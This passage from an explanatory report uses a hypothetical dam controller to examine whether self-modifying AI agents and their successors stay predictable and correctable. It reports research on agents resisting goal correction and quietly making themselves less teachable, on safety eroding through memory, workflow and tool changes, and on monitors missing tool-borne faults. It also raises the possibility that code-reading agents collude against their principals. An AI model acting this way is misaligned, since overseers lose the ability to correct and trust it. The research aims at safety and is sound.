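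Goal preservation can make matters worse if the original goal was wrong. If the owner told the controller to keep the houses dry and forgot about people in the riverbed, a realistic controller would preserve this mistake, and Everitt and colleagues expect such an agent to resist when its designers try to correct the goal. They also warn that a realistic agent whose goal is supposed to change as it learns what people want may modify itself to stop learning. People could then accurately predict far ahead what the agent will pursue, but they would have more trouble changing it.

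The theorem describes ideal agents that maximise an explicit score. An agent built on a language model normally does not consult such a score when it writes itself a note or a new tool, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the agent's goals to stay the same. Everitt and colleagues add that agents built to maximise their score at every step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to change their utility functions.

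### Whether people can still correct it

If nobody can predict all of a system's changes or rely on it to keep a good goal, people will need to correct it as it changes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that ordinary safety tests don't show whether people will be able to do this. Tests examine the system's present policy, but its future behaviour also depends on how it learns. They call a self-modifying agent *teachable* if it can still take in new information from people, such as corrections and revised rules, after any series of changes that its controls permit.

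An agent could become unteachable without resisting anyone. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that learns from both task rewards and human correction, and gradually edits its learning rule to give correction less weight. It keeps getting better at its task, so it looks fine in tests, but corrections change it less and less.

Suppose the controller's limit has reached 850 and the owner tells it to go back to 600. If each correction moves the limit halfway to the target, one correction lowers it to 725, which the channel can carry. If the controller has edited its learning rule so that each correction moves the limit only 1 per cent of the way, the owner needs 23 corrections to get it below 800. At one correction per large storm, that takes more than two years. The owner could not have detected this difference by measuring the releases on the first day.

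Wang and colleagues therefore want inspectors to give the system a fixed set of corrections and measure how far its behaviour changes. The dam's owner could do this every May on a copy of the controller. Wang and colleagues also think an agent may have an incentive to become less teachable, because correction can interfere with whatever it is trying to maximise. The realistic agent's resistance to a new goal is a clear example, at least in theory.

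To prevent harmful changes, they build on a *two-gate rule* from their 2025 paper. The rule concerns how much a learner can conclude from limited data. Suppose a controller classifies storms as dangerous or harmless by fitting a curve to past storms. If it can use any curve with ten adjustable coefficients, it can match every possible pattern of labels on ten storms of different sizes, so a perfect fit to ten storms is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly. The *VC dimension* of a family of classifiers is the largest number of cases for which the family can match every possible pattern of labels. Here it is ten. A learner that adds coefficients whenever this improves the fit can keep improving its fit to past storms without getting better at judging new ones.

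The 2025 paper proves that the usual guarantees of learning theory still hold after self-modification only if the VC dimension of all the rules the learner could reach, taken together, stays below a fixed number. The paper's rule for self-modification accepts a change only if it passes two tests.

1. *Validation.* On a separate set of examples, the new version's error rate must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which a measured error rate is likely to be wrong, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having.
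2. *Capacity.* The new version must stay within a family of rules whose VC dimension is at most K. People must choose this family before they look at the validation examples.

If ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, the measured improvement must be at least 0.05. Even if the test overstated the old error by 0.02 and understated the new one by 0.02, the real improvement would still be at least 0.01. Because each change lowers the true error rate by at least that much, a learner that starts at 0.30 can change at most 20 times if the best rule in the family has an error rate of 0.10. Someone planning the town's defences could then allow for at most 20 retunings instead of an endless series.

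But the rule requires a lot of data. The error margin ε is roughly the square root of (K + log(1/δ))/n, where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. If K is 10, δ is 0.05 and the formula's unspecified constant is 1, reducing ε to 0.02 takes about 32,500 storms. At ten storms a year, that is more than three thousand years of records. The owner could use simulated storms, but would depend on the simulation being right.

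The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent and that their pattern stays the same. A system that changes its surroundings can break this assumption, as the silt did. The rule also limits only the kind of error the examples measure. A controller could get better at classifying storms, pass both gates every time, and still release more water when people are in the riverbed. In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues extend the rule to teachability, so that a change must preserve or improve the system's usefulness and keep its correctability above a minimum.

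Neither version helps if the system can edit the gates. Wang and colleagues recognise this and propose protecting them with fixed hardware, outside approval or a further gate that guards the first. They admit that the further gate leads to a regress, which they don't claim to solve. Outside enforcement seems the most practical choice, and for the dam it again means putting the important part where the controller can't reach it.

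Their evidence that a system can stay visibly competent while becoming harder to correct is very weak so far. In what they call a toy study, they trained two versions of a classifier on artificial data, stopping one after a fixed amount of training and the other after 2.4 times that amount. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. They then gave both versions the same small correction and measured the improvement on similar examples they had held back. The first version gained 0.0050 and the second 0.0044. But the reported spreads are 0.0039 and 0.0033, about six times the difference between the gains, so there may be no real effect. The second version also didn't rewrite itself in any interesting way, since it only trained for longer.

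Hard limits on what a system can do might be safer than trying to keep it teachable. Wang and colleagues accept that such limits are often the best immediate defence, but argue that a self-modifying system may change how it interprets and obeys them. This applies to limits inside the system, such as an instruction not to release more than 600, but much less to a gate that physically can't open any further. Correction is most necessary where nobody can build a physical limit like this, which probably includes much of what people want AI agents to do.

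### Agents that rewrite their own code

Researchers have already built agents that modify themselves. One of the best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues use tests instead.

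One experiment started with a simple coding agent, built around a language model, that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, a program selected an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The selected agent examined records of its test results, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. If the new version still worked and could still edit code, it joined the archive. The best agent completed 50 per cent of a sample of real software repairs, compared with 20 per cent for the first. On a second set of coding tasks, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. When the original agent made all the changes instead, progress soon slowed, so the agents' changes seem to have made them better at improving themselves.

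The winner would have been hard to forecast from the early scores. Twice in its ancestry, a new version scored lower than its parent, but then produced descendants that beat every earlier agent. Many of the changes were ordinary improvements, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing it all, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and selected them only for coding skill. They warn that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify bad behaviour over generations. They also kept fixed both the language model and the program that ran the tests and selected the agents.

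Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. An inspector who tests such an agent between tasks may never see the version that carries out the task.

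### What happens to their safety

Other experiments measure whether agents become less safe as they modify themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps it follows). None of the changes was meant to make the agents less safe.

Memory had a surprisingly large effect. A coding agent built on a large Qwen3 model worked through ordinary software repairs three times and wrote down the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent when it had access to these notes, although its weights had not changed. The share of harmful requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

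A seemingly harmless change to a coding system's workflow did similar damage. An automatic method improved the workflow by having the system write three solutions and choose the best, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to choose more detailed answers, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful.

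Changes to the model's weights also made agents less safe. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports results for one agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. The agent completed unsafe actions in 39.5 per cent of tests before it trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks, and in 55.3 per cent afterwards.

The timing of such changes matters as much to a planner as their size. In models that trained themselves, safety declined gradually. But a customer-service agent that learned from its records behaved steadily for fifty rounds, then became much less safe by round sixty. Between these two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. Extending the trend from the first fifty rounds would not have predicted the drop. Part of the problem was that the agent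 learned so easily from feedback. A system needs to respond to correction from the right people without treating every customer's high rating as guidance on how to behave.

The results for tools are harder to interpret because there was no earlier version of the agents to compare them with. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of test cases. This shows that the agents write and use tools carelessly, but not that self-modification made them worse.

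*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) supports the finding about memory. Its agents stored experiences only from harmless tasks, and the researchers tested them with harmful requests every 20 steps. The success rate of these requests rose sharply at first and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

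*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, because it ran each self-modifying agent alongside a copy that couldn't modify itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In the 720 final tests, the self-modifying agents completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the fixed copies. But the self-modifying agents committed 316 safety failures, while the fixed copies committed none.

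The contrast between 316 and zero is misleading on its own, because the method searched for tests that the fixed copy passed and the self-modifying agent failed. Das and colleagues also report results for all the versions of the tests they tried. The self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the fixed copies failed 833 (24 per cent). This comparison probably still exaggerates the difference, since the search kept revising the tests to widen it. The results show that self-modification can cause failures, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

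Together, these experiments make it reasonable to forecast, roughly, that an agent that modifies itself to do its tasks better will probably become less safe unless somebody checks for this. A planner can use this forecast to decide how often to test, or whether to allow the changes at all, but can't tell from it which failure to prepare for. For example, one agent in the study by Das and colleagues wrote a tool that removed private details from a document only if the agent requested it, so forgetting the request was enough to expose them.

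Simple remedies have helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Extra safety training raised a self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, but the model was still less safe than before it trained itself.

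Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the answer goes out. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor caught about 90 per cent of the failures that came from changed memory or instructions, but only 55 per cent of those that came from tools. An agent's reasoning can look safe when the fault is inside a tool it wrote weeks earlier, so reviewers would also have to inspect the tool or its output.

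## When the system builds its successors

After thirty years the dam's controller wears out, and the owner has it write the specification for its replacement. The controller derives a short specification from its records, which requires the replacement to keep the lake below 99 metres with as few gate movements as possible. A contractor trains a new controller that meets this specification in every simulated storm. The old controller never released more than 600 cubic metres a second, because its program set that limit. The specification omits the limit, so the new controller releases 900 whenever this saves a gate movement, although the channel through the town can carry only 800.

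When a controller modifies itself, most of its program usually stays the same from one change to the next, so earlier tests still tell an inspector something. A successor may have an entirely different design. The old controller's record is evidence about a written rule, while the new controller is a trained network, so the owner has to start collecting evidence again. (A self-modification that replaced the whole program would cause the same problem.)

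A successor can also run alongside the system that built it. Suppose the owner keeps the old controller as a backup with its own gate, and corrects the new one so that both stay within the limit of 600. In a large storm each releases 600, so the channel receives 1,200, a problem an engineer would miss by checking either controller alone.

While the old controller still works, the owner can also run both controllers on the same simulated storms and examine every case where they disagree. This would have revealed the release of 900. If a system rewrites itself instead, the owner can make this comparison only if somebody kept a copy of the old version.

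### Approving acts that nobody can foresee

The comparison shows where the two controllers differ, but not which is right. A successor that is better at its job will often differ because it has found something the old controller missed.

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Deep Blue's opponents were in this position, and so is anyone who designs a system more capable than themselves. The designer has to approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will sense, what internal state it will be in or what it will do. Simulation helps only partly, because the approval also has to cover situations that nobody simulated.

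*Vingean reflection* means reasoning about a system under this restriction. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* explains that Deep Blue's programmers did this. They could rely on Deep Blue to try to win because they knew how it searched possible continuations of the game.

Theorists express the restriction by saying that a successor's acts may appear only "inside quantifiers", meaning in statements about *every* act or *some* act. This rules out "On 3 March it will release 410", which names a particular act, but allows "In every storm, whatever it releases will be at most 600". An engineer can establish the second statement without predicting any release, by installing a gate that can't open wide enough to release more than 600.

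A machine that designs its successor may have to rely on general statements about it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of its environment can only use models that fit inside that environment. For example, a controller with one gigabyte of memory can't hold an exact copy of a ten-gigabyte successor.

Approval on general grounds is only as good as the property chosen. "Never more than 600" is easy to state and enforce. "Never does anything the townspeople would object to" is closer to what the town wants, but nobody knows how to check it for every storm.

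### Löb's theorem and tiling agents

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied machines that approve their successors by mathematical proof. Researchers call such machines *tiling agents* because the two hoped for a property that would repeat from one generation to the next, as a tile repeats across a floor. A proof seems ideal for this because it can cover infinitely many actions at once.

Suppose the old controller releases water only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the release will not flood anyone. Its successor is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The old controller will hand over control of the gate only if it can prove that the successor is safe.

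1. It can't list the successor's releases, so it has to approve them all at once.
2. It can read the successor's code, which shows that the successor makes a release only after proving it safe.
3. To conclude that the releases *are* safe, it must also prove that whatever the successor proves is true.
4. The two controllers share their axioms, so it must prove that its own axioms lead only to true conclusions about safety.

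The fourth step fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers:

> If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

Here φ is any statement, ⊢ means "proves", and □φ means "PA has a proof of φ". If a system can prove "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can therefore show that its own proofs about a question are reliable only when it can already prove the answer.

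Let φ be the false statement "a release of 900 floods nobody". A controller that trusted all its own proofs could prove that φ is true if φ is provable. By Löb's theorem it could then prove φ itself, and would open the gate to 900. The same argument works for any statement, so the controller's proofs would not show that anything is true.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system can prove that if φ has a proof, φ is true. Adding "φ is false" to its axioms gives a larger system, which can prove that φ has no proof in the original one. This amounts to the larger system proving its own consistency, since adding "φ is false" can cause a contradiction only if the original system proves φ. By Gödel's theorem, the larger system must then be inconsistent, so the original system proves φ.

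The old controller can still approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same claim about T₁, and so on. A controller with T₅₀ can approve a successor with T₄₉, which can approve one with T₄₈. The fiftieth successor has only T₀ and can't approve another that also reasons from T₀. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this descent through successively weaker theories the *Löbian obstacle*.

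An owner who needs only fifty generations could start with T₅₀, and even T₀ is strong enough for most engineering calculations. The obstacle matters more for a line of machines with no planned end, or one whose designers don't know how many generations there will be.

### Partial solutions

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Each gives an infinite series of agents in which every agent can justify starting the next, and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. The paper also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The new controller would propose releases and the old one would judge each of them. The old controller would then not need to trust the new one in general, but much of the new controller's speed would be lost.

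Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, widely used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning. It presents two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. *Working through a small tiling result* keeps ordinary logic but has a program prove that safety proofs *will exist* when needed, instead of proving safety directly. It says the method will probably be brittle.

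*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with probability, for which Löb's theorem does not hold. In the paper's terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to change the other. The paper studies agents that choose whatever action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Its first theorem assumes that an agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it decides. Any plan in which the agent rewrites itself then has the same value as a plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole plan at the start, which leaves no later decision-maker for it to trust.

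Their second theorem lets the agent choose one action at a time, but it has to assume that the agent coordinates well with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, it will press red, even though pressing green twice pays the most. The theorem rules out such failures by assumption, so the agent trusts its own decisions mainly because the theorem assumes they are good. Demski and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results mathematical sketches.

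Work from 2026 has mostly set new goals. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that full certification of a successor is impossible and proposes approximate trust over a limited period. MATS's *Abram Demski* outlines a project to model human progress and AI progress as two *logical inductors*, which assign and revise probabilities for unproved statements, and to study when one should trust the other. Levine reports that other researchers have had a computer check proofs that use Löb's theorem, but those proofs are about cooperation between programs. All this makes the problem look less hopeless for agents that reason with probabilities, but it doesn't yet give the dam's owner anything to use.

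Even a complete solution would leave uncertainty about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that a machine's proofs about its environment rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. The controller's proof that a release of 600 floods nobody depends on how much water the channel can carry. If silt has reduced that to 500, the release will flood the streets even though the proof is valid.

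### Fifty generations

Without proofs, planners have to estimate how likely successors are to keep a good property. Suppose each new controller keeps the limit of 600 with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all fifty generations keep it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, the same as for the earlier forecast that had to hold for fifty years.

Now suppose that engineers check every new controller, and catch and repair nine failures in ten. Only one controller in 1,000 then goes into service without the limit, and the chance rises to

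> 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The checks make an enormous difference, but there is still a one-in-twenty chance of losing the limit somewhere along the way.

Both figures assume that every generation runs the same risk, whatever happened before it. This can be too pessimistic. For example, one original design in a hundred might have a flaw that makes it leave the limit out of its successor's specification, while the other ninety-nine and all their descendants always pass it on. The first handover would still fail with probability 0.01, but the limit would survive fifty generations with probability 0.99.

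It can also be far too optimistic, because each design may be a little less like anything the engineers know than the last. If the chance of losing the limit starts at 0.01 and grows by 5 per cent a generation, and nobody checks, the probability that the limit survives fifty generations is only about 0.12.

Checking can deteriorate in the same way. Suppose each controller checks its own successor, and each generation has a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing the line's ability to check. After that, each new controller is as likely to lose the limit as it would be without checking. The chance that the limit survives fifty generations falls from 0.95 to about 0.87. The town can avoid this drop by having people, or a program outside the line of controllers, do the checking.

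### Traits that pass through training data

Some links between generations are hard to see. When developers train one model on another's output, a trait may pass between the models even if the developers read or filter the text first.

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can pass on preferences through data that seem unrelated to them, an effect called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment under different conditions in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experiment has four steps.

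1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as wolves, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000.
3. They train a "student" model on these numbers, without showing it the instruction about wolves.
4. They ask the student in 50 different ways about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

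Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. It was then trained only on numbers, which would have given a reader no reason to think of wolves. After this training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent of its answers, and in 97.9 per cent in a different version of the experiment.

The effect depended heavily on how the researchers trained the student. They mostly used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* determines its size. For a block of 16 million weights (4,000 by 4,000), an addition of rank 8 has 64,000. In the first version of the experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 20.8 per cent of its answers at rank 8, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A love of dolphins did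 not pass to the student at any rank, and Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The figure of 97.9 per cent comes from a student whose prompt called it ChatGPT in both training and the test. When the researchers gave the same student a prompt calling it Qwen, it mentioned wolves in only 0.9 per cent of its answers, less often than before training.

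Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. This is fairly reassuring about accidental inheritance, especially where developers train all of a successor's weights. The experiments used small models and harmless preferences, so they don't show that a dangerous goal would be passed on in the same way. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish how that training works.

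The fragility makes such traits hard for an inspector to detect. If a trait appears in 98 per cent of answers under one prompt and 1 per cent under another, a test that uses only the second prompt will probably miss it. The successor could then pass the test but show the trait when a customer used the first prompt.

A follow-up by Schrodi and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. As Nief and colleagues summarise it, the student picks up the trait from the parts of the data where it and the teacher would have predicted different text, and leaving those parts out of training removes the effect. The inspector would need access to both models to find them.

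Inherited traits make it less safe to assume, as the arithmetic does, that successors' faults are independent. If ten successors learn from one teacher, a fault passed on through the data could appear in all ten, just as one broken cable disabled both the radar and the telephone at the level crossing.

### How much AI development AI systems do

In the wolf experiments, people chose the teacher, the data and the student. In AI companies, models now do a growing share of such work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of this share in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the index uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, a model does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from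 a general instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* stresses that Anthropic does not claim that Claude can build its successor by itself.

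Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't examine, and it notes that its own models made the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate AI's contribution to a piece of work, the whole index will be too high or too low. The index also measures shares of work, but a few human decisions about what to train and release may shape a successor more than thousands of routine tasks.

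Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor examined every action before the agents could carry it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automatic review and passed about 50 of them to people. Business Today reports that it flagged one or two transcripts in 1,000. At that rate, the agents must have produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people received about one in every one to two million through this process.

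People still choose the goals and can refuse to release a model, so current models do not yet build their successors alone. But the specification for the dam's new controller left something out, and people would have noticed only if they had read it closely. Anthropic itself warns that using more AI to develop AI could make the resulting systems harder for people to understand or control.

### Testing each generation afresh

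A defender of the planning argument can reply that people can test each successor as though it were the first. If they can find out what it does, people don't have to know what it inherited or from where.

This is a good reply when successors are infrequent. If 3,000 varied simulated storms produce no failure, the owner can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in such storms is below 1 in 1,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). The town can easily run those tests once every thirty years. If a new controller arrived every week and the tests took a month, the owner would have to delay the successors or approve them on less evidence.

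Automatic tests also have a limit that more testing doesn't remove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that decide without human help whether to accept a new version. It proves that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else if the candidates can be any programs. The proof is closely related to Rice's theorem and uses the contrary controller's trick by constructing a candidate that is bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate does not help. An owner can still have a gate that accepts only good versions, for example by demanding a proof, but it will also reject infinitely many good ones, which may be acceptable for a dam.

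Their second result is more worrying in practice because it doesn't require such trickery. Suppose the owner tests each controller on 20 storms and counts only correct answers that arrive within a minute. The first controller handles all 20 storms correctly but takes two minutes each time, so it scores 0. Its successor handles one storm correctly and quickly, gets another wrong, and handles the other 18 correctly but slowly. The owner accepts it because it scores 1, even though it handles one fewer storm correctly. If each later generation changes in the same way, the score keeps rising as the controllers get worse, until the tenth successor scores 10 and handles only 10 storms correctly.

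Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests periodically with a larger limit. If the owner allowed three minutes, the first successor would score 19 and its predecessor 20, so the loss would be obvious. This works as long as somebody thinks to relax the right limit. The town's loss might equally involve a kind of storm that the test set never included.

The other reply is that forecasting should improve along with the systems. A model that can design a better controller can presumably also help test one, by inventing harder storms or reading code that engineers don't have time to read. People would then have better tools for assessing each successor than they had for the one before. This is plausible, and if the tools improve faster than the successors become harder to predict, whole-course predictability could rise over the generations.

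But a checker that comes from the same line as the successor may share its faults. Suppose, as before, that 1 new controller in 100 loses the limit and that an independent checker misses a tenth of these failures. If, in half of these failures, the checker shares the controller's fault and always misses it, but still misses only a tenth of the rest, it misses 55 per cent overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). The chance that the limit survives fifty generations then falls from 0.95 to about 0.76.

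There is a little evidence that this happens. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises a study by Fornasiere and colleagues, who found that such oracles do significantly worse when built from a model that is not itself safe. They tested a worst case, in which the unwanted traits were fully present, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

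A checker might also have a reason to approve a related system. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots that can read each other's code do cooperate. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" is true if it has a proof. It therefore has one by Löb's theorem, which also prevents a machine from trusting all its own proofs. Levine warns that agents which can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for. The result is about idealised programs and doesn't show that current models would collude.

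The owner could instead use an older checker that has been studied for years and is unrelated to the new design. It is less likely to share the successor's faults, but also less likely to interpret correctly what the successor is doing. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether an oracle built from an early version of a model can still audit a later one, so an owner can't yet know for how many generations a trusted checker will remain useful.

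## How engineers approve and limit systems that change

Older industries also have to decide whether an approval still holds after a system has changed. Chemical plants replace pipes, airlines install new software, and hospitals update the programs that read scans. Engineers and regulators review each change, forbid changes, approve a range of changes in advance, or limit what the system can do no matter how it changes. The first three approaches protect the planning argument's constancy premise. Limits mainly protect independence, and they also reduce how much people have to foresee.

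### Reviewing each change

In March 1974, staff at the Nypro chemical plant at Flixborough in England found a cracked reactor leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The managers had the reactor removed and a bypass pipe fitted between the two reactors on either side so that production could continue. On 1 June the bypass burst. The cyclohexane formed a cloud and exploded, killing 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room.

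According to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, nobody had drawn the design, calculated whether the bent pipe and its flexible joints would hold, or pressure-tested the installed pipe. Chemistry World reports that someone apparently sketched the layout in chalk on the workshop floor. HSE adds that a fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have caused the rupture, so a review might not have prevented it. But any earlier safety study no longer applied, because it described the plant with all its reactors.

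A smaller change had helped to cause the crack. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the engineer Mundy explains that staff had been spraying cooling water on the reactor to dilute a minor leak, and an additive in the water made the steel crack. Mundy isn't sure that a review would have caught this, since spotting the danger might have required both a chemist and a corrosion specialist.

Chemical companies now use a procedure called *management of change*. The US version, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to do the following.

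1. Before the change, consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it.
2. Inform and train the workers it affects before they start up that part of the plant.
3. Update the safety information and procedures.
4. If the modification is significant enough to alter the safety information, carry out a further review before startup.

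The employer must also revalidate the whole hazard analysis at least every five years, which may reveal a change that nobody reported. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* recommends matching the depth of the study to the hazard, the extent of the change and the worst accident it could cause.

The procedure works only if somebody recognises that something has changed. In November 1998 a storm cut the power at the Equilon refinery in Washington State, leaving a tall drum about 7 per cent full of hot, tarry oil. Nobody had altered the equipment. The next day, the staff decided to open the drum because its sensors read 230 degrees Fahrenheit (110°C), far below the usual 800. They had measured only the cool outer layer of the oil. Hot vapour escaped from the core and caught fire, killing six people. *Management of Change*, a bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation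 Board, concludes that companies should also review unusual conditions, and that workers need written limits so they can recognise when conditions have become unusual.

Organisational changes are also easy to overlook. After the 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule, to add mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts to it. OSHA replied that the rule already covered such changes where they affected the plant. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) rates this response unacceptable. As of August 2026, the rule's list of changes still did not mention them.

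Even a good procedure for managing change is tiresome to follow. In *Common Failures in Management of Change*, Clarke (2019), an insurer's engineer with nearly 25 years of plant visits, writes that management of change is probably the part of process safety he sees companies abuse most often, except possibly permits to work. Mundy warns that a slow review can delay safety improvements and that people may bypass it.

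The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. This is sensible for a valve, but an inspector who relied on the exemption would have approved the dam's new controller. The controller satisfied its specification in every test and still released 900 cubic metres a second, because the specification left out the limit of 600.

Change control works best when changes are few and people make them. The controller that retunes itself after every large storm makes about ten changes a year, and a team could review each one. If an AI agent writes itself 1,000 notes a day, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 21 people a full working day. A note that looks harmless alone may also be dangerous in combination with an older one.

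### Freezing the system

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays the same after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting in service. Its AI safety roadmap calls for assuring each in a different way. For learned AI, developers can do this during design and validation, according to the FAA's explanation in Urban Air Mobility News. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning AI may adapt in ways that make it perform worse and less safely than the version that passed review.

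To freeze the dam's controller, the owner would finish its training, store the exact file, test it and approve only that file. Before each start, a separate computer would calculate a *hash*, a short number derived from the whole file. Altering even one weight would almost certainly change the hash, so the owner could detect a change without understanding the weights.

The first guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in 2021, also covered models that stay fixed after approval. EASA proposed its first rules on AI in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that these rules would cover systems that assist people or work with them, and that a second proposal would adapt the general framework to each branch of aviation. In a paper for a conference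 in September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed the newest edition of its guidance as a proposal.

Freezing a system stops it from modifying itself, but its surroundings can still change. The controller whose releases silted up the channel was frozen for thirty years. An owner can also freeze too little of the system. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once it could read its own notes, even though its weights hadn't changed. The approved version of such an agent would have to include its memory, tools, instructions and scaffolding, and the agent would then lose the benefit of keeping notes.

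A frozen system also keeps its mistakes. When its developers correct them, the new version needs its own approval, so freezing turns continuous change into a series of successors. This is still a large gain, because the town knows when each change happens and can test the new version first.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

A program that looks for tumours in scans may improve if its maker retrains it on scans from more hospitals. Applying for permission every time would be slow and expensive. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approve some future changes together with the original device. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan have three parts.

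1. The *description of modifications* lists the changes the maker intends to make and how far they may go.
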